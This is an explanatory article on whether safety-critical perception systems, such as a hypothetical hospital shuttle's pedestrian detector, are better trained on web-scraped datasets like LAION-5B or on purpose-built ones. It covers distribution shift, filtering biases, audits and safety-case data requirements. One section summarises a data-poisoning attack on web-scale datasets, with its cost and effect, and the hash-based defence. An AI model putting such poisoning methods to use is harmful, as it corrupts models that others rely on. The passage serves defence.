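# Choosing between large web-scraped and context-specific training datasets for safety-critical perception

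## What perception systems learn from data and what safety engineering asks of them

A perception component is the learned part of a machine that turns the output of cameras, lidar (laser ranging), radar or medical scanners into statements about the world, such as "there is a pedestrian 20 metres ahead". Instead of writing its rules by hand, engineers give a neural network many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match them. The choice of examples therefore strongly affects what the component can recognise, which makes it a safety decision when the machine is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can hurt people or damage property or the environment.

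Training examples come from two main sources. A web-scraped dataset is a large collection that somebody else gathered automatically from the internet for other purposes, with little or no filtering. Engineers design, collect and label a context-specific dataset to represent the conditions in which one system will operate. Web-scraped data are cheap and hugely varied, but they have biases that nobody has fully measured. The makers of a context-specific dataset can say what is in it, although it is expensive to build and comparatively small. Most real systems use some of each kind of data.

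As an example, a hypothetical hospital wants a driverless shuttle to carry patients, visitors and staff between the car park, the main entrance and the outlying wards. The shuttle follows a fixed route at no more than 15 km/h, day and night, on roads shared with pedestrians. A forward-facing colour camera feeds a pedestrian detector, which draws a box around each person in the image, and the shuttle brakes when a box lies in its path. The people on the site differ from an ordinary street crowd. Some use wheelchairs or walking frames, some wear gowns and push drip stands, porters wheel beds across the road, and ambulance crews work at night in reflective clothing. The path to the car park is poorly lit, unlike the main entrance.

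### Training a pedestrian detector

Training of the usual, supervised kind needs examples with the answers attached. Here each example is a camera image, and its label is the answer that a human annotator has supplied: a box around every person, marked "pedestrian". The network holds millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in an image and puts out boxes, and a formula known as the loss measures how far those boxes are from the annotator's. The loss goes up when the network misses a person, reports one who is not there, or puts the box in the wrong place. An algorithm then nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of images, and repeats this many thousands of times. If x₁ to xₙ are the training images, y₁ to yₙ their labels, f the network and ℓ the loss on one image, the quantity that training drives down is the average

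(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

The training procedure's only definition of a pedestrian is the set of labeled examples. If annotators forget to draw boxes around people in wheelchairs, the loss falls when the network fails to detect them too. The US National Academies' consensus report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) therefore treats the training examples as the component's specification, which in ordinary software would be a written document.

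A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a network will work on new ones, because a network with many parameters can nearly memorise its training set. Engineers therefore count its errors on a test set of images not used in training. Very often they create the test set by randomly splitting one large collection, so the test images come from the same cameras, streets and seasons as the training images.

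Labels cost money, so developers seldom train a network from scratch. They start with pretraining, a broad first round of training on a very large dataset, which teaches the network general visual features. Much pretraining needs no human labels, because the network learns by filling in deleted parts of images or by matching images with the text that accompanied them. Developers then fine-tune the network on a smaller labelled dataset for the specific task. A model with very broad pretraining that developers can adapt to many tasks is called a foundation model. A well-known example in vision is CLIP, which learned from internet-scale collections of images and text.

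### What an average error leaves out

The error rate on a test set is an average that depends on the mix of cases in the set. Suppose that 95 percent of the pedestrians in the shuttle's test set appear in daylight and the detector misses 1 percent of them, while it misses 20 percent of those who appear at night. The overall miss rate is only 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 percent. At a site where half of the pedestrians appear at night, the same detector would miss 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5 percent.

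The average miss rate is the sum of pₖ × eₖ over all conditions k, where pₖ is the share of pedestrians who appear in that condition and eₖ is the miss rate there. The engineer calculates it using the shares in the test set, but the actual average depends on the shares at the hospital. If no pedestrians in the test set appear in a condition, the miss rate there doesn't affect the reported average.

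Such a difference between training data and the data a model receives in use is called distribution shift. In the lecture *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) pointed out that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If most inputs in operation come from a region that the training data cover poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

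Training tends to make this worse, because the easiest way to lower average error is to get the common cases right. The National Academies committee gives the example of medical imaging systems that are trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital with a very different patient mix. A network can also reach a low average error by relying on incidental features of the data. The committee mentions one that distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background, and a test set with the same snowy backgrounds would not have revealed the problem.

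The loss of accuracy from a shift varies considerably. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on night images from EuroCity Persons, a collection of European street scenes. When trained on daytime images, the detectors had miss rates of 20.0 and 19.0 percent (averaged over a range of false-alarm settings). Training on real night images lowered these rates to 14.0 and 16.0 percent, which removed 30 percent of the first detector's misses and 16 percent of the second's but left most of them. The drop was steeper in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), where a small detector trained only on daytime scenes generalised extremely poorly to night scenes. Adding night images to the training data improved its performance, but the gains shrank as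 the share of night images grew.

Cars already on the road show something similar at the level of the whole system. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. The Honda CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's standard night test, which used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Researchers then ran track tests with an adult dummy dressed in black, with reflective strips on the limbs and joints in a pattern like that on road workers' outfits. Neither the CR-V nor a Mazda CX-5 slowed for this dummy at any of three levels of street lighting. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run of the study.

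IIHS does not know why the Honda and Mazda systems failed, so the result doesn't prove a gap in their training data. The sensors or the braking logic may be at fault. The cause matters little to the hospital, because its ambulance crews may well wear strips like these, and a good score with the standard dummy gave no warning of the failure. Newer cars generally do better at night. *AAA*, an AASHTO Journal article on tests by the American motoring association of that name, reports that cars avoided 60 percent of night-time impacts in 2025, compared with none in 2019. But high-visibility clothing still had mixed effects in those tests, from improving avoidance to preventing detection completely.

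### Operating conditions, tolerable risk and the safety case

Safety engineers start with the system's intended use. They first write down the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work, including places, weather, light, speeds and other road users. The shuttle's ODD might name the route, the 15 km/h limit, day and night, rain but no snow or thick fog, and pedestrians with and without mobility aids. Outside these conditions, the shuttle should stop or not set off.

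Next, the engineers list the ways the system could do harm and estimate how likely and how severe each one is, which together give the risk. No system has zero risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable, and this varies by setting. Dietterich's lecture gives the example of a lorry on a motorway when a car cuts in from the left. The possible harms range from dented metal to death, and the acceptable risk of death is 1 in 10⁸ hours, or one death in roughly 11,000 years of continuous driving. The engineers divide a target like this among the subsystems, including the perception component.

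Finally, they assemble a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. One claim in the shuttle's safety case would be that the detector finds wheelchair users on the car park path at night. For a learned component, most of the evidence for such a claim has to come from data.

### Two engineering habits

According to Dietterich, machine learning researchers have traditionally aggregated data from as many sources as possible, often using data that people had collected for some other purpose. The National Academies committee similarly says that machine learning researchers usually assume the data already exist, whereas safety engineers have to specify what data they need before anybody collects it. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, said in the feature *Making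 Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that safety engineers "restrict the domain to achieve a certain safety performance", while machine learning researchers want a model that generalises everywhere. Dietterich added in the same article that machine learning researchers watch average accuracy and safety engineers worry about the worst case.

The lecture, the feature and the report express one body of opinion, and they are not independent sources: Dietterich sat on Pappas's committee. Their shared opinion rests more on argument and professional experience than on any count of how projects gather their data. The argument is still good, and it centers on a specific technical idea, coverage.

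Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the conditions, and combinations of conditions, that the ODD lists. The National Academies committee writes that a model should not be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, but with cameras and lidar it is hard to say where that coverage ends. Two photographs of the same porter, taken one step apart, can differ in most of the three million numbers that make up a one-megapixel colour image, so even similar scenes can be far apart in raw pixels. Whether a dataset contains a scene can therefore be judged only in terms that somebody has named, such as night, rain or wheelchair. An ODD supplies these terms, but someone has to add them afterwards to a collection that grew without a plan.

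Foundation models add to the difficulty because the range of environments they suit is defined only implicitly, by whatever their training data covered. The committee grants that this breadth makes the models versatile and could be useful where conditions vary. It also makes their range harder to characterise from a safety perspective. According to the National Academies summary, the scale of the data and models has so far made it virtually impossible to trace an output back to its causes.

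On ImageNet, a standard benchmark in which a model names the object in a photograph, researchers regard an error rate of 5 percent as excellent. The best result the committee cites is 97.0 percent accuracy, or a 3 percent error rate. Safety engineers expect critical subsystems to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Even the 3 percent error rate is thirty million times that limit, and the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

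ImageNet error rates and functional safety targets are only roughly comparable. An ImageNet error is one wrong name for one picture, whereas functional safety standards commonly count dangerous failures per hour of operation, and the shuttle's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian. Errors on successive frames are not independent, because whatever hides a person in one frame, such as glare, a dark coat or an unusual posture, is usually still there in the next. If they were independent, seven misses in a row at 5 percent each would have a probability of 0.05⁷, less than one in a billion, and seven frames take well under a second. The Honda and the Mazda had plenty of time to react to the dummy in reflective strips, but neither slowed in any run. Conditions in which the detector fails persistently endanger people, and a higher average score does little to rule out such conditions.

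Neither kind of dataset will bring a detector to 10⁻⁹ by itself. The committee expects the surrounding system to handle the remaining errors with additional sensors, fault detection and more cautious behaviour when the detector's output is uncertain. The choice of data determines how many errors the rest of the system must catch and whether the engineers know where to expect them.

### Four uses of data

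The shuttle's engineers choose between web-scraped and context-specific data at four points where data enter the project, and the case for each kind is different at each point.

1. Pretraining data give the network its general visual features. Variety and quantity count for a lot here, and no hospital can photograph as much of the world as the web contains.
2. Fine-tuning data turn those features into a detector for this task, with this camera, at this height above the road. They settle in practice what the shuttle treats as a pedestrian.
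3. Test data supply evidence for the safety case, so they have to stand for the site itself. The National Academies committee wants a separate verification team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data.
4. Runtime monitoring needs data to build and tune the runtime monitor, a separate check that runs during operation and flags inputs the detector may not handle. Some of these data must come from outside the ODD, because a monitor that should notice snow or thick fog needs examples of them. Others must resemble daily operation closely, such as the comparatively small set with which engineers calibrate the detector's own statements of confidence.

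A web-scraped collection that works well for pretraining may therefore be useless as a test set for the car park path. Fine-tuning and testing also draw on the same scarce images. If the engineers fine-tune the detector on their only fifty night-time pictures of ambulance crews, they can no longer use those pictures to measure how it performs on crews it was not trained on.

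## How a web-scraped dataset is made, what it contains and what can be checked

For pretraining, the shuttle's engineers would probably start from images that others have already collected. One well-documented public collection is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned images that the non-profit LAION assembled between September 2021 and January 2022. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was made in enough detail to work out which images each step tends to lose or favour.

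### From web page to captioned image

LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that an organisation of the same name has built up since 2008. At the time, a monthly snapshot covered about 3 billion pages. LAION's software searched the code of these pages for images with alt-text, the short description that a page's author can attach to an image for screen readers to read aloud or search engines to index. The software paired each image with its alt-text, and nobody drew boxes around objects or assigned categories.

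An image enters a web-scraped dataset only if someone took it, posted it on a public page and wrote a description. Product shots and holiday pictures easily meet these conditions, but hardly anyone has a reason to publish and caption a photograph of a hospital car park at night with a porter at its edge.

Alt-text is also a weak label. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that it can be search-engine spam or an incoherent list of keywords. Even an accurate description rarely mentions everyone in the picture. "Staff celebrate the new entrance" could correctly describe a picture with a wheelchair user in the background, but a network would learn nothing about wheelchairs from that caption.

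The software then sorted the pairs by language. English accounts for 2.32 billion pairs, and more than 100 other languages account for 2.26 billion, most often Russian, French, German, Spanish and Chinese. The text in the remaining 1.27 billion pairs was too short or too odd to classify, and was often the name of a product or place.

The languages of a dataset's captions affect which places it covers. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examines captions about 20 chosen subjects in three web collections, including the English part of LAION's cleaned re-release. More than 70 percent of the captions that could be tied to a location came from 15 countries. Captions in Spanish, Greek, Hindi and Japanese came mostly from regions where people speak those languages, so adding languages widens the geographic coverage. Countries with more images tended to have more varied ones, but the correlation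 was only moderate.

Countries with larger economies also seem to be mentioned more often in captions. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, counted country names, capitals and similar references in the captions of five image-text collections and compared each country's share with its share of world GDP. The average correlation was 0.78. They did not establish where the photographs were taken. The United States led four of the collections, but Iceland, with about 400,000 inhabitants, led the fifth, which suggests that mentions reflect what people like to write about at least as much as where they live.

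### What the filter keeps

Most of the selection happened in the next step. After dropping pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each remaining image matched its caption. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers u and a caption into a list v of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity

s = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

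which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26 (a multilingual version of CLIP handled the latter). About 90 percent of the original 50 billion images fell below these thresholds.

A low score can mean that the caption is wrong, or that the caption is right but CLIP does not recognise what is in the picture, and the filter discards the pair either way. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that some good pairs were lost this way, partly because they used a small version of CLIP, as the larger ones were not available when they began. OpenAI never published CLIP's 400 million training pairs, so no one can look up which subjects were too rare in them.

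*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) tested the same kind of filter on CommonPool, a large unfiltered web collection. CLIP filtering was more likely to exclude material relating to non-Western regions and to LGBTQ+ identity. Groups that were already scarce in the pool lost a larger fraction of their images than common groups, which increased the imbalance between them.

The same thing could happen to rare road scenes. If a condition makes up a share p of the images before filtering, and the filter keeps a fraction r of all images and a fraction rₖ of those showing the condition, the condition's share after filtering is p × rₖ / r. Suppose one image in a million shows a porter pushing a bed across a road, and the filter keeps 10 percent of images overall but only 2 percent of these. Their share drops to one in five million. Such images look like outliers to whoever is cleaning the data, and outliers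 are often errors. But a safety function needs some of these images, because they show the situations in which a detector with good average performance is most likely to fail.

Removing duplicates involves a similar trade-off. LAION discarded some redundant images but left many. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 700 million images in the English part, roughly a third, are duplicates. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports an even higher share for captions, 54 percent. The most common "link" in the English part is the word "UNLIKELY", which appears 33,142 times, probably because of a software error. The second most common leads to a blank white image on a website for computer drivers.

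Deduplication stops repeated images from dominating training, and it makes the reported dataset size a better measure of how many distinct images the dataset contains. But Webster and colleagues compare images using compressed CLIP features, which summarise the whole picture. Two frames of the same road, one with a small, distant pedestrian and one without, may have nearly identical features. The pair is valuable for training a pedestrian detector, but an aggressive threshold could remove one of the frames.

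Web-scraped datasets can also contain near-copies of test images, and a model trained on these could score well on the tests from memory. *DataComp* (2023) reports that a search of CommonPool for near-copies of images from standard test sets flagged about 2.8 percent of the downloaded samples. Schuhmann and colleagues did not consider overlap a serious threat to their own results, noting that OpenAI had found few cases where it changed CLIP's scores much. The shuttle's engineers can avoid the overlap by testing on photographs that have never been online.

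### A dataset made of links

LAION distributes the web addresses of images, not the images themselves. For each image-caption pair, its files also contain the caption, the image's height and width, the CLIP score, and automatic estimates of whether the image has a watermark or sexual content. Users have to download the images from the original websites, and Schuhmann and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the images will still be there.

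Many images in web-scraped datasets can no longer be downloaded from their links. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, recovered 90.7 percent of the image-text pairs in LAION-400M, using a copy they downloaded in September 2022, when the collection was about a year old. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that 8.77 million of 12.8 million CommonPool pairs (69 percent) were recoverable. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, tried 1,004,277 links from LAION's 2024 re-release and retrieved 464,161 images (46 percent).

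Two teams that train on LAION-5B a few years apart therefore train on different pictures, and there is no reason to assume that the missing pictures are a random selection. LAION also changed the list. It withdrew the dataset in 2023 after researchers reported harmful content in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024.

As a result, the dataset contains little information about each picture's origin. A web address records where a picture was in 2021 or 2022, but not who took it, when, or with what camera. Schuhmann and colleagues write that nobody can know how far back the material goes. They recommend the dataset for academic research only and advise against using it in deployed systems without carefully investigating the resulting models.

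### What a web photograph lacks for perception

The shuttle has to judge how far away a pedestrian is as well as whether one is there. With a single camera, that takes calibration, the measured relation between directions in the world and positions in the image. For a simple camera, a person of height H metres who appears h pixels tall stands at a distance of

d = f × H / h,

where f is the focal length in pixels. Take someone 1.7 metres tall who appears 100 pixels tall. With f = 1,000 the distance is 17 metres, and with f = 2,000 it is 34 metres. The picture can look the same in both cases. LAION's metadata give the height and width of an image but no focal length, no mounting height and no lidar reading against which to check an estimate.

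Web images also differ from the shuttle's in viewpoint and in how large people appear. Girrbach and colleagues ran an automatic person detector over all of LAION-400M, whose images come resized to 256 by 256 pixels, and found that most people occupy less than 10 percent of the picture. The shuttle's pedestrians can be much smaller. If its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and takes square one-megapixel images, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead is 85 pixels tall and perhaps 25 wide, which is 0.2 percent of the picture. In LAION-400M's format, the same pedestrian would be 22 pixels tall. Girrbach and colleagues dropped every box with a side under 30 pixels, which was sensible for their purpose because perceived gender becomes hard to recognise at that size. This removed 77 million of the 277 million people they had detected, so their demographic statistics leave out the people most like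 the shuttle's distant pedestrians.

Capture conditions are also mostly unknown. An engineer can see that a picture is dark, but can't tell whether the scene was dark or the exposure was short, or what edits the photographer made. The pedestrians also have no bounding boxes, so engineers would have to label them before using the collection for fine-tuning.

### Driving video from YouTube

Video recorded from cars is closer to what the shuttle's camera sees. *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenDV-2K, then the largest public collection of driving video, built mainly from YouTube. Its YouTube part has 1,747 hours of front-view driving and 60.2 million frames. nuScenes, a widely used research dataset recorded with known, fixed sensors, has 5.5 hours from two cities.

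Yang and colleagues estimate that the videos cover at least 40 countries and 244 cities. They used the language model GPT to infer these figures from the videos' titles, not from records of where the cars drove. All 2,139 videos came from 43 uploaders, chosen for the length and quality of their recordings, with an average of about 40 hours per uploader. The 60 million frames therefore reflect the cars, routes and habits of 43 people or channels. The cameras are uncalibrated, but Yang and colleagues consider the variety of cameras an advantage for a model that has to work with unfamiliar ones. They report that their model generalized to driving datasets it had not seen.

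Their cleaning procedure shows how easily a filter can remove safety-relevant scenes. They cut the start and end of each video to remove introductions and subscription reminders. To remove distorted or entirely black frames, they captioned each frame with an image-description model and checked the captions for keywords such as "watermark", "blurry" and "dark". A caption for an ordinary unlit street could also contain "dark". Web video includes heavy snow and night driving, but an engineer who wants night scenes from such a collection should first count how many the cleaning removed.

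Dashcam footage has further defects. *GHOST* (Frelek, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 hours of it from 14 cities for a system that predicts where a vehicle can drive. Its examples include watermarks, rain artefacts, strong lens distortion, tilted cameras, mountings from low on the bonnet to high in a lorry's windscreen, and fades between scenes. None of the footage came with labels or calibration.

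Frelek and colleagues recovered some of the missing information with structure-from-motion, which estimates the camera's motion by tracking visual features from frame to frame. The result has the right shape but an unknown scale, so one unit might be 100 metres or a kilometre. This was enough for their purpose because they only needed to mark the driven path in the image. They assumed that each video came from one camera, that one simple lens model fitted all the footage, and that the camera's height above the road stayed constant. Their software discarded frames where the reconstruction showed movement but gave no valid path, which removed about 100,000 frames and left 650,000. Feature tracking is harder in darkness and rain, so a team using this method for safety work should check whether the discarded 13 percent came mainly from night and bad weather.

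### Audits of bias and label error

In the audit of the LAION re-release, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues detected faces in their 464,161 images and dropped those smaller than 48 by 48 pixels, which left 79,902. They then used two face-analysis programs, FairFace and DeepFace, to estimate age, gender and race. In both sets of estimates, people aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented, men were the majority, and 50 to 60 percent of the faces were classed as White. Women were over-represented among the young and under-represented among the middle-aged and old. This gap matters for a hospital, where many patients and visitors are older women.

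The direction of these imbalances is well supported, since both programs found the same one, but the percentages are rough. In the smaller half of the sample, with 37,331 faces, random sampling gives a margin of error of at most 0.51 percentage points. Yet FairFace put the share of men at 57 to 61 percent, while DeepFace put it above 70. This difference is around twenty times the margin of error, and a larger sample would not reduce it. FairFace also picks the right age group only 60 percent of the time on its own benchmark.

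Other audits report similar findings. A vision-language model labeled about 5 million random images from MONET, a newer web-derived collection, and could answer "unknown" when the evidence was weak. *MONET* (2026) reports that European and North American settings dominate the collection and attributes this largely to the collections it drew from. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of CommonPool, found identity documents and other personal data, so a hospital that trains on such a dataset may also be acquiring such data.

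A dataset's composition also carries over into the models trained on it. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M and counted how often men and women appear alongside particular words. A linear fit on these counts predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The result concerns associations between gender and words, not failures to detect pedestrians, but it weakens the argument that a large enough model averages out such imbalances.

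Label errors are harder to count in captions, which have no single right answer, than in the boxes that Girrbach and colleagues added around people. One person checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5 percent of them. Another 10 percent had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5 percent lacked a box for a person in the image. Because the sample was small, the true share of images with a missing box could be between about 4 and 12 percent. A detector trained on these boxes would learn the same omissions.

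### Biases nobody has measured

Known biases like these are easier for the hospital to manage than unknown ones. The engineers know that older women are scarce in LAION's images, so they can collect more pictures of them or test how the scarcity affects the system.

The published audits concentrate on demography, but many other biases could be measured, for example by counting wheelchairs, walking frames, hospital beds or reflective clothing. Girrbach and colleagues generated a written description of every person they kept, so a keyword search of those descriptions would give a first estimate. The estimate would include the errors of the model that wrote the descriptions, so somebody would have to check a sample by eye.

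Searching a dataset doesn't reveal a missing condition that nobody has thought to look for. Before the IIHS crash tests, probably few engineers would have searched a training set for reflective strips on people's limbs and joints. A dataset of any size can therefore lack something important without anyone noticing. LAION-5B, despite its billions of images, also contains nothing that first appeared on the roads after January 2022.

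Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, argue for collecting data with a specific question in mind instead of hoping that a generic pool will contain the answer. They discuss Tiny Images, a dataset of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel pictures, which its makers withdrew in 2020 after other researchers found racist and misogynistic categories in it. The makers said that the dataset was too large, and the pictures too small, for people to inspect. Automatic labelling has since made size less of an obstacle, as the work on LAION-400M shows, but a program still counts only the categories it is given.

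### Sampling and searching

Some claims about a web-scraped dataset can be verified. The simplest method is to draw items at random and have people inspect them. Suppose the engineers define a fault in advance, say a caption that has nothing to do with its picture, and find none in 300 items. If the true fault rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the items are faulty. (A handy approximation for a clean sample of n items is 3/n.)

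One percent of a billion items is 10 million, so the dataset could still contain millions of faults. To lower the limit to one in a million, the engineers would need to check about 3 million items and find no faults, which would take about 8,300 hours at ten seconds per item.

Ten million unrelated captions scattered over a billion pictures may do little harm in pretraining, because neural networks tolerate a lot of random label noise. But a fault rate doesn't show whether the faults are scattered. They could all be in images of one condition that the shuttle will encounter every night.

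Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare conditions. If one image in 100,000 shows a wheelchair user at night, a billion-image dataset has 10,000 such pictures, but a sample of 300 has a 0.3 percent chance of including one. Embedding search helps find them. LAION published an index of its images' CLIP features, so a user can type "person in a wheelchair on a road at night" and get the images whose features are closest to those of the text. The engineers can do this for every pedestrian type and lighting condition in the ODD, look through the top few hundred results, and record how many show the condition.

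Finding matching images through a search is good evidence that the dataset contains a condition. An empty result is much harder to interpret, because the search uses the same model that filtered the dataset. If CLIP only weakly associates pictures of drip stands with the words "drip stand", those pictures were less likely to get into the dataset, and any that did are less likely to appear in the results.

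Biderman and Scheirer recommend a less demanding practice from software engineering called smoke testing, which means running a short list of useful but incomplete checks. For web images, they suggest looking for hate speech and pornography and checking whether a few kinds of site dominate the sources. The hospital could add its own checks, such as measuring the share of night scenes and counting the distinct cameras or uploaders.

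### Poisoning and integrity checks

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to corrupt the data. An attacker can poison a dataset by planting training examples that make a model fail in a way the attacker has chosen. Datasets like LAION's are lists of links, so the content behind a link can change after the list is published. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could have gained control over 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M for 60 US dollars.

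That is about 40,000 images, far more than an attack needs. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack by altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, in their own copy of the data. The trained model misclassified the targeted picture in 60 percent of cases. A random audit of 300 items would have less than one chance in a thousand of including any of the altered images.

As a defence, Carlini and colleagues propose that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anything in the file does. Anyone who downloads the dataset then discards the images that don't match their hashes. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, maintainers added hashes to six collections, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. Three large web datasets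 released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

Checking images against their original hashes discards usable data, because it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash that ignores small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft an image that passes the check.

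Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the attack and found none, though their search for LAION-400M ends in August 2022. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used the defence in their 2026 audit, checking the images against LAION's hashes. It only works for images that were sound when the maintainer computed the hashes. If the shuttle's engineers use such a collection, they should download it once with the check switched on, keep that copy and record its hashes, so that they can at least state in the safety case exactly which images the detector was pretrained on.

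## How a context-specific dataset is specified, built and checked

A context-specific dataset starts from a hazard at the site. For the hospital, the obvious one is that the shuttle hits a pedestrian. The engineers work from this hazard towards individual images and write down at each step what the next step has to deliver. Anyone who later asks why the dataset contains 20 recordings of a porter pushing a bed in the rain can use this record to trace them back to the collision they should help prevent.

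### From hazard to image

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through most of this chain for a self-driving car in Britain in daylight. They required the car as a whole to stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derived the detector's requirements from this. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must find the pedestrians on it or within a metre of it, and locate them to within 50 centimetres. It may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in five, because the next component in the car ignores changes that last a single frame.

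Gauerhof and colleagues give 50 metres as the distance a car needs to brake comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, losing 20 km/h per second. But a car travelling at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) with a constant deceleration of 5.56 m/s² stops after 16.7² / (2 × 5.56) = 25 metres, so the other half of the distance covers reaction time or a safety margin. Such figures are worth recalculating because they determine how far away the pedestrians in the dataset have to be.

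The shuttle drives at 15 km/h, or 4.17 m/s. Some of its passengers are frail, so suppose the engineers allow only gentle braking at 1 m/s². It then needs 4.17² / 2 = 8.7 metres to stop, plus 4.2 metres for one second of reaction time. They round the total of 12.9 metres up to 15. One branch of the shuttle's chain could look like this:

| Step | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| System hazard | The shuttle hits a pedestrian on the car park path |
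| Safety requirement | The shuttle stops before it reaches anyone in its path |
| Performance requirement on the detector | From 15 metres inwards, it misses any one pedestrian in at most one frame in five, day or night |
| Data requirement | The dataset includes wheelchair users on the unlit path at all distances up to 25 metres |
| Collection plan | Volunteers in wheelchairs cross the path on six evenings, two of them wet, in front of the shuttle's own camera |
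| Annotation rules | The box encloses the person and the wheelchair, including parts hidden behind other objects |
| Validation | A second team compares the recordings with ordinary footage from the path |

### Four properties of the data

The University of York's method for building the safety case of a learned component is known as AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out its six stages. The engineers define the component's role in the system, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model, prepare the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. Each stage adds claims and evidence to the safety case. In the data stage, the engineers write requirements under four headings:

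- **Relevance** is the extent to which the data represent the operating environment and the system itself, including its camera.
- **Completeness** is the extent to which the data contain all the conditions that the engineers have identified as affecting the model, for every class of object.
- **Accuracy** concerns errors and variation in recording, processing and labelling, which must stay small enough for the model to meet its safety requirements.
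- **Balance** concerns the number of examples of each class. Equal numbers are the ideal, but a sufficient number of each is the practical aim.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate relevance, accuracy and balance with a hypothetical detector for British stop signs. Their example images come from Germany, so making the data relevant means removing signs that Britain doesn't use. For accuracy, every bounding box must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. For balance, the team discards surplus speed-limit signs and merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class. Merging makes the class sizes more even, but the detector can then no longer tell a deer warning from a toad warning, which is harmless only if the car reacts to both in the same way.

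Completeness is the most demanding requirement. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. It requires data for every viable combination, up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 for each sign.

Balance also conflicts with relevance. If a third of the shuttle's training images show wheelchair users, the detector has many examples to learn from, but the images no longer reflect how often wheelchair users appear on the site, so any average error calculated on those images has to be reweighted to match the site.

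### A driving dataset that fails the requirements

Gauerhof and colleagues used the same four headings to judge JAAD, a public collection of video recorded from cars to study how pedestrians behave at crossings. That purpose makes JAAD much closer to the task than anything scraped from the web.

The dataset still failed most of the requirements. The videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, and include no British pelican crossings. They show children and a man with a buggy, but Gauerhof and colleagues found no people with disabilities, little or no variety of skin colour, and nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket. Fog, sunset and running pedestrians are also missing. Most pedestrians are very close to the car, although the detector has to work at 50 metres. No images show the effects of a scratched lens or other wear. The makers name the software they used to draw the boxes,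 but there is no account of how anyone checked them.

Gauerhof and colleagues judged that JAAD met both camera requirements, but one of these judgements looks generous. They wanted similar cameras because lenses differ in distortion, vignetting and colour fringing, yet they accepted JAAD's consumer cameras because of their resolution.

They then trained a detector on the collection. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm settings, was 29 percent for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. For fully visible pedestrians, it was 8 percent at heights of 100 to 200 pixels and 47 percent at 50 to 75 pixels. It rose to 62 percent for pedestrians of the smaller size who were more than three-quarters hidden. These figures may understate the miss rate at the distance that matters, because with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 50 metres away is 34 pixels tall, smaller than any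 pedestrian they scored.

Small, fully visible pedestrians had a lower miss rate in the snow scenes (39 percent) than overall. The snow in these videos was on the ground and none was falling, so an engineer who marked "snow" as covered would still have no evidence about detection during snowfall.

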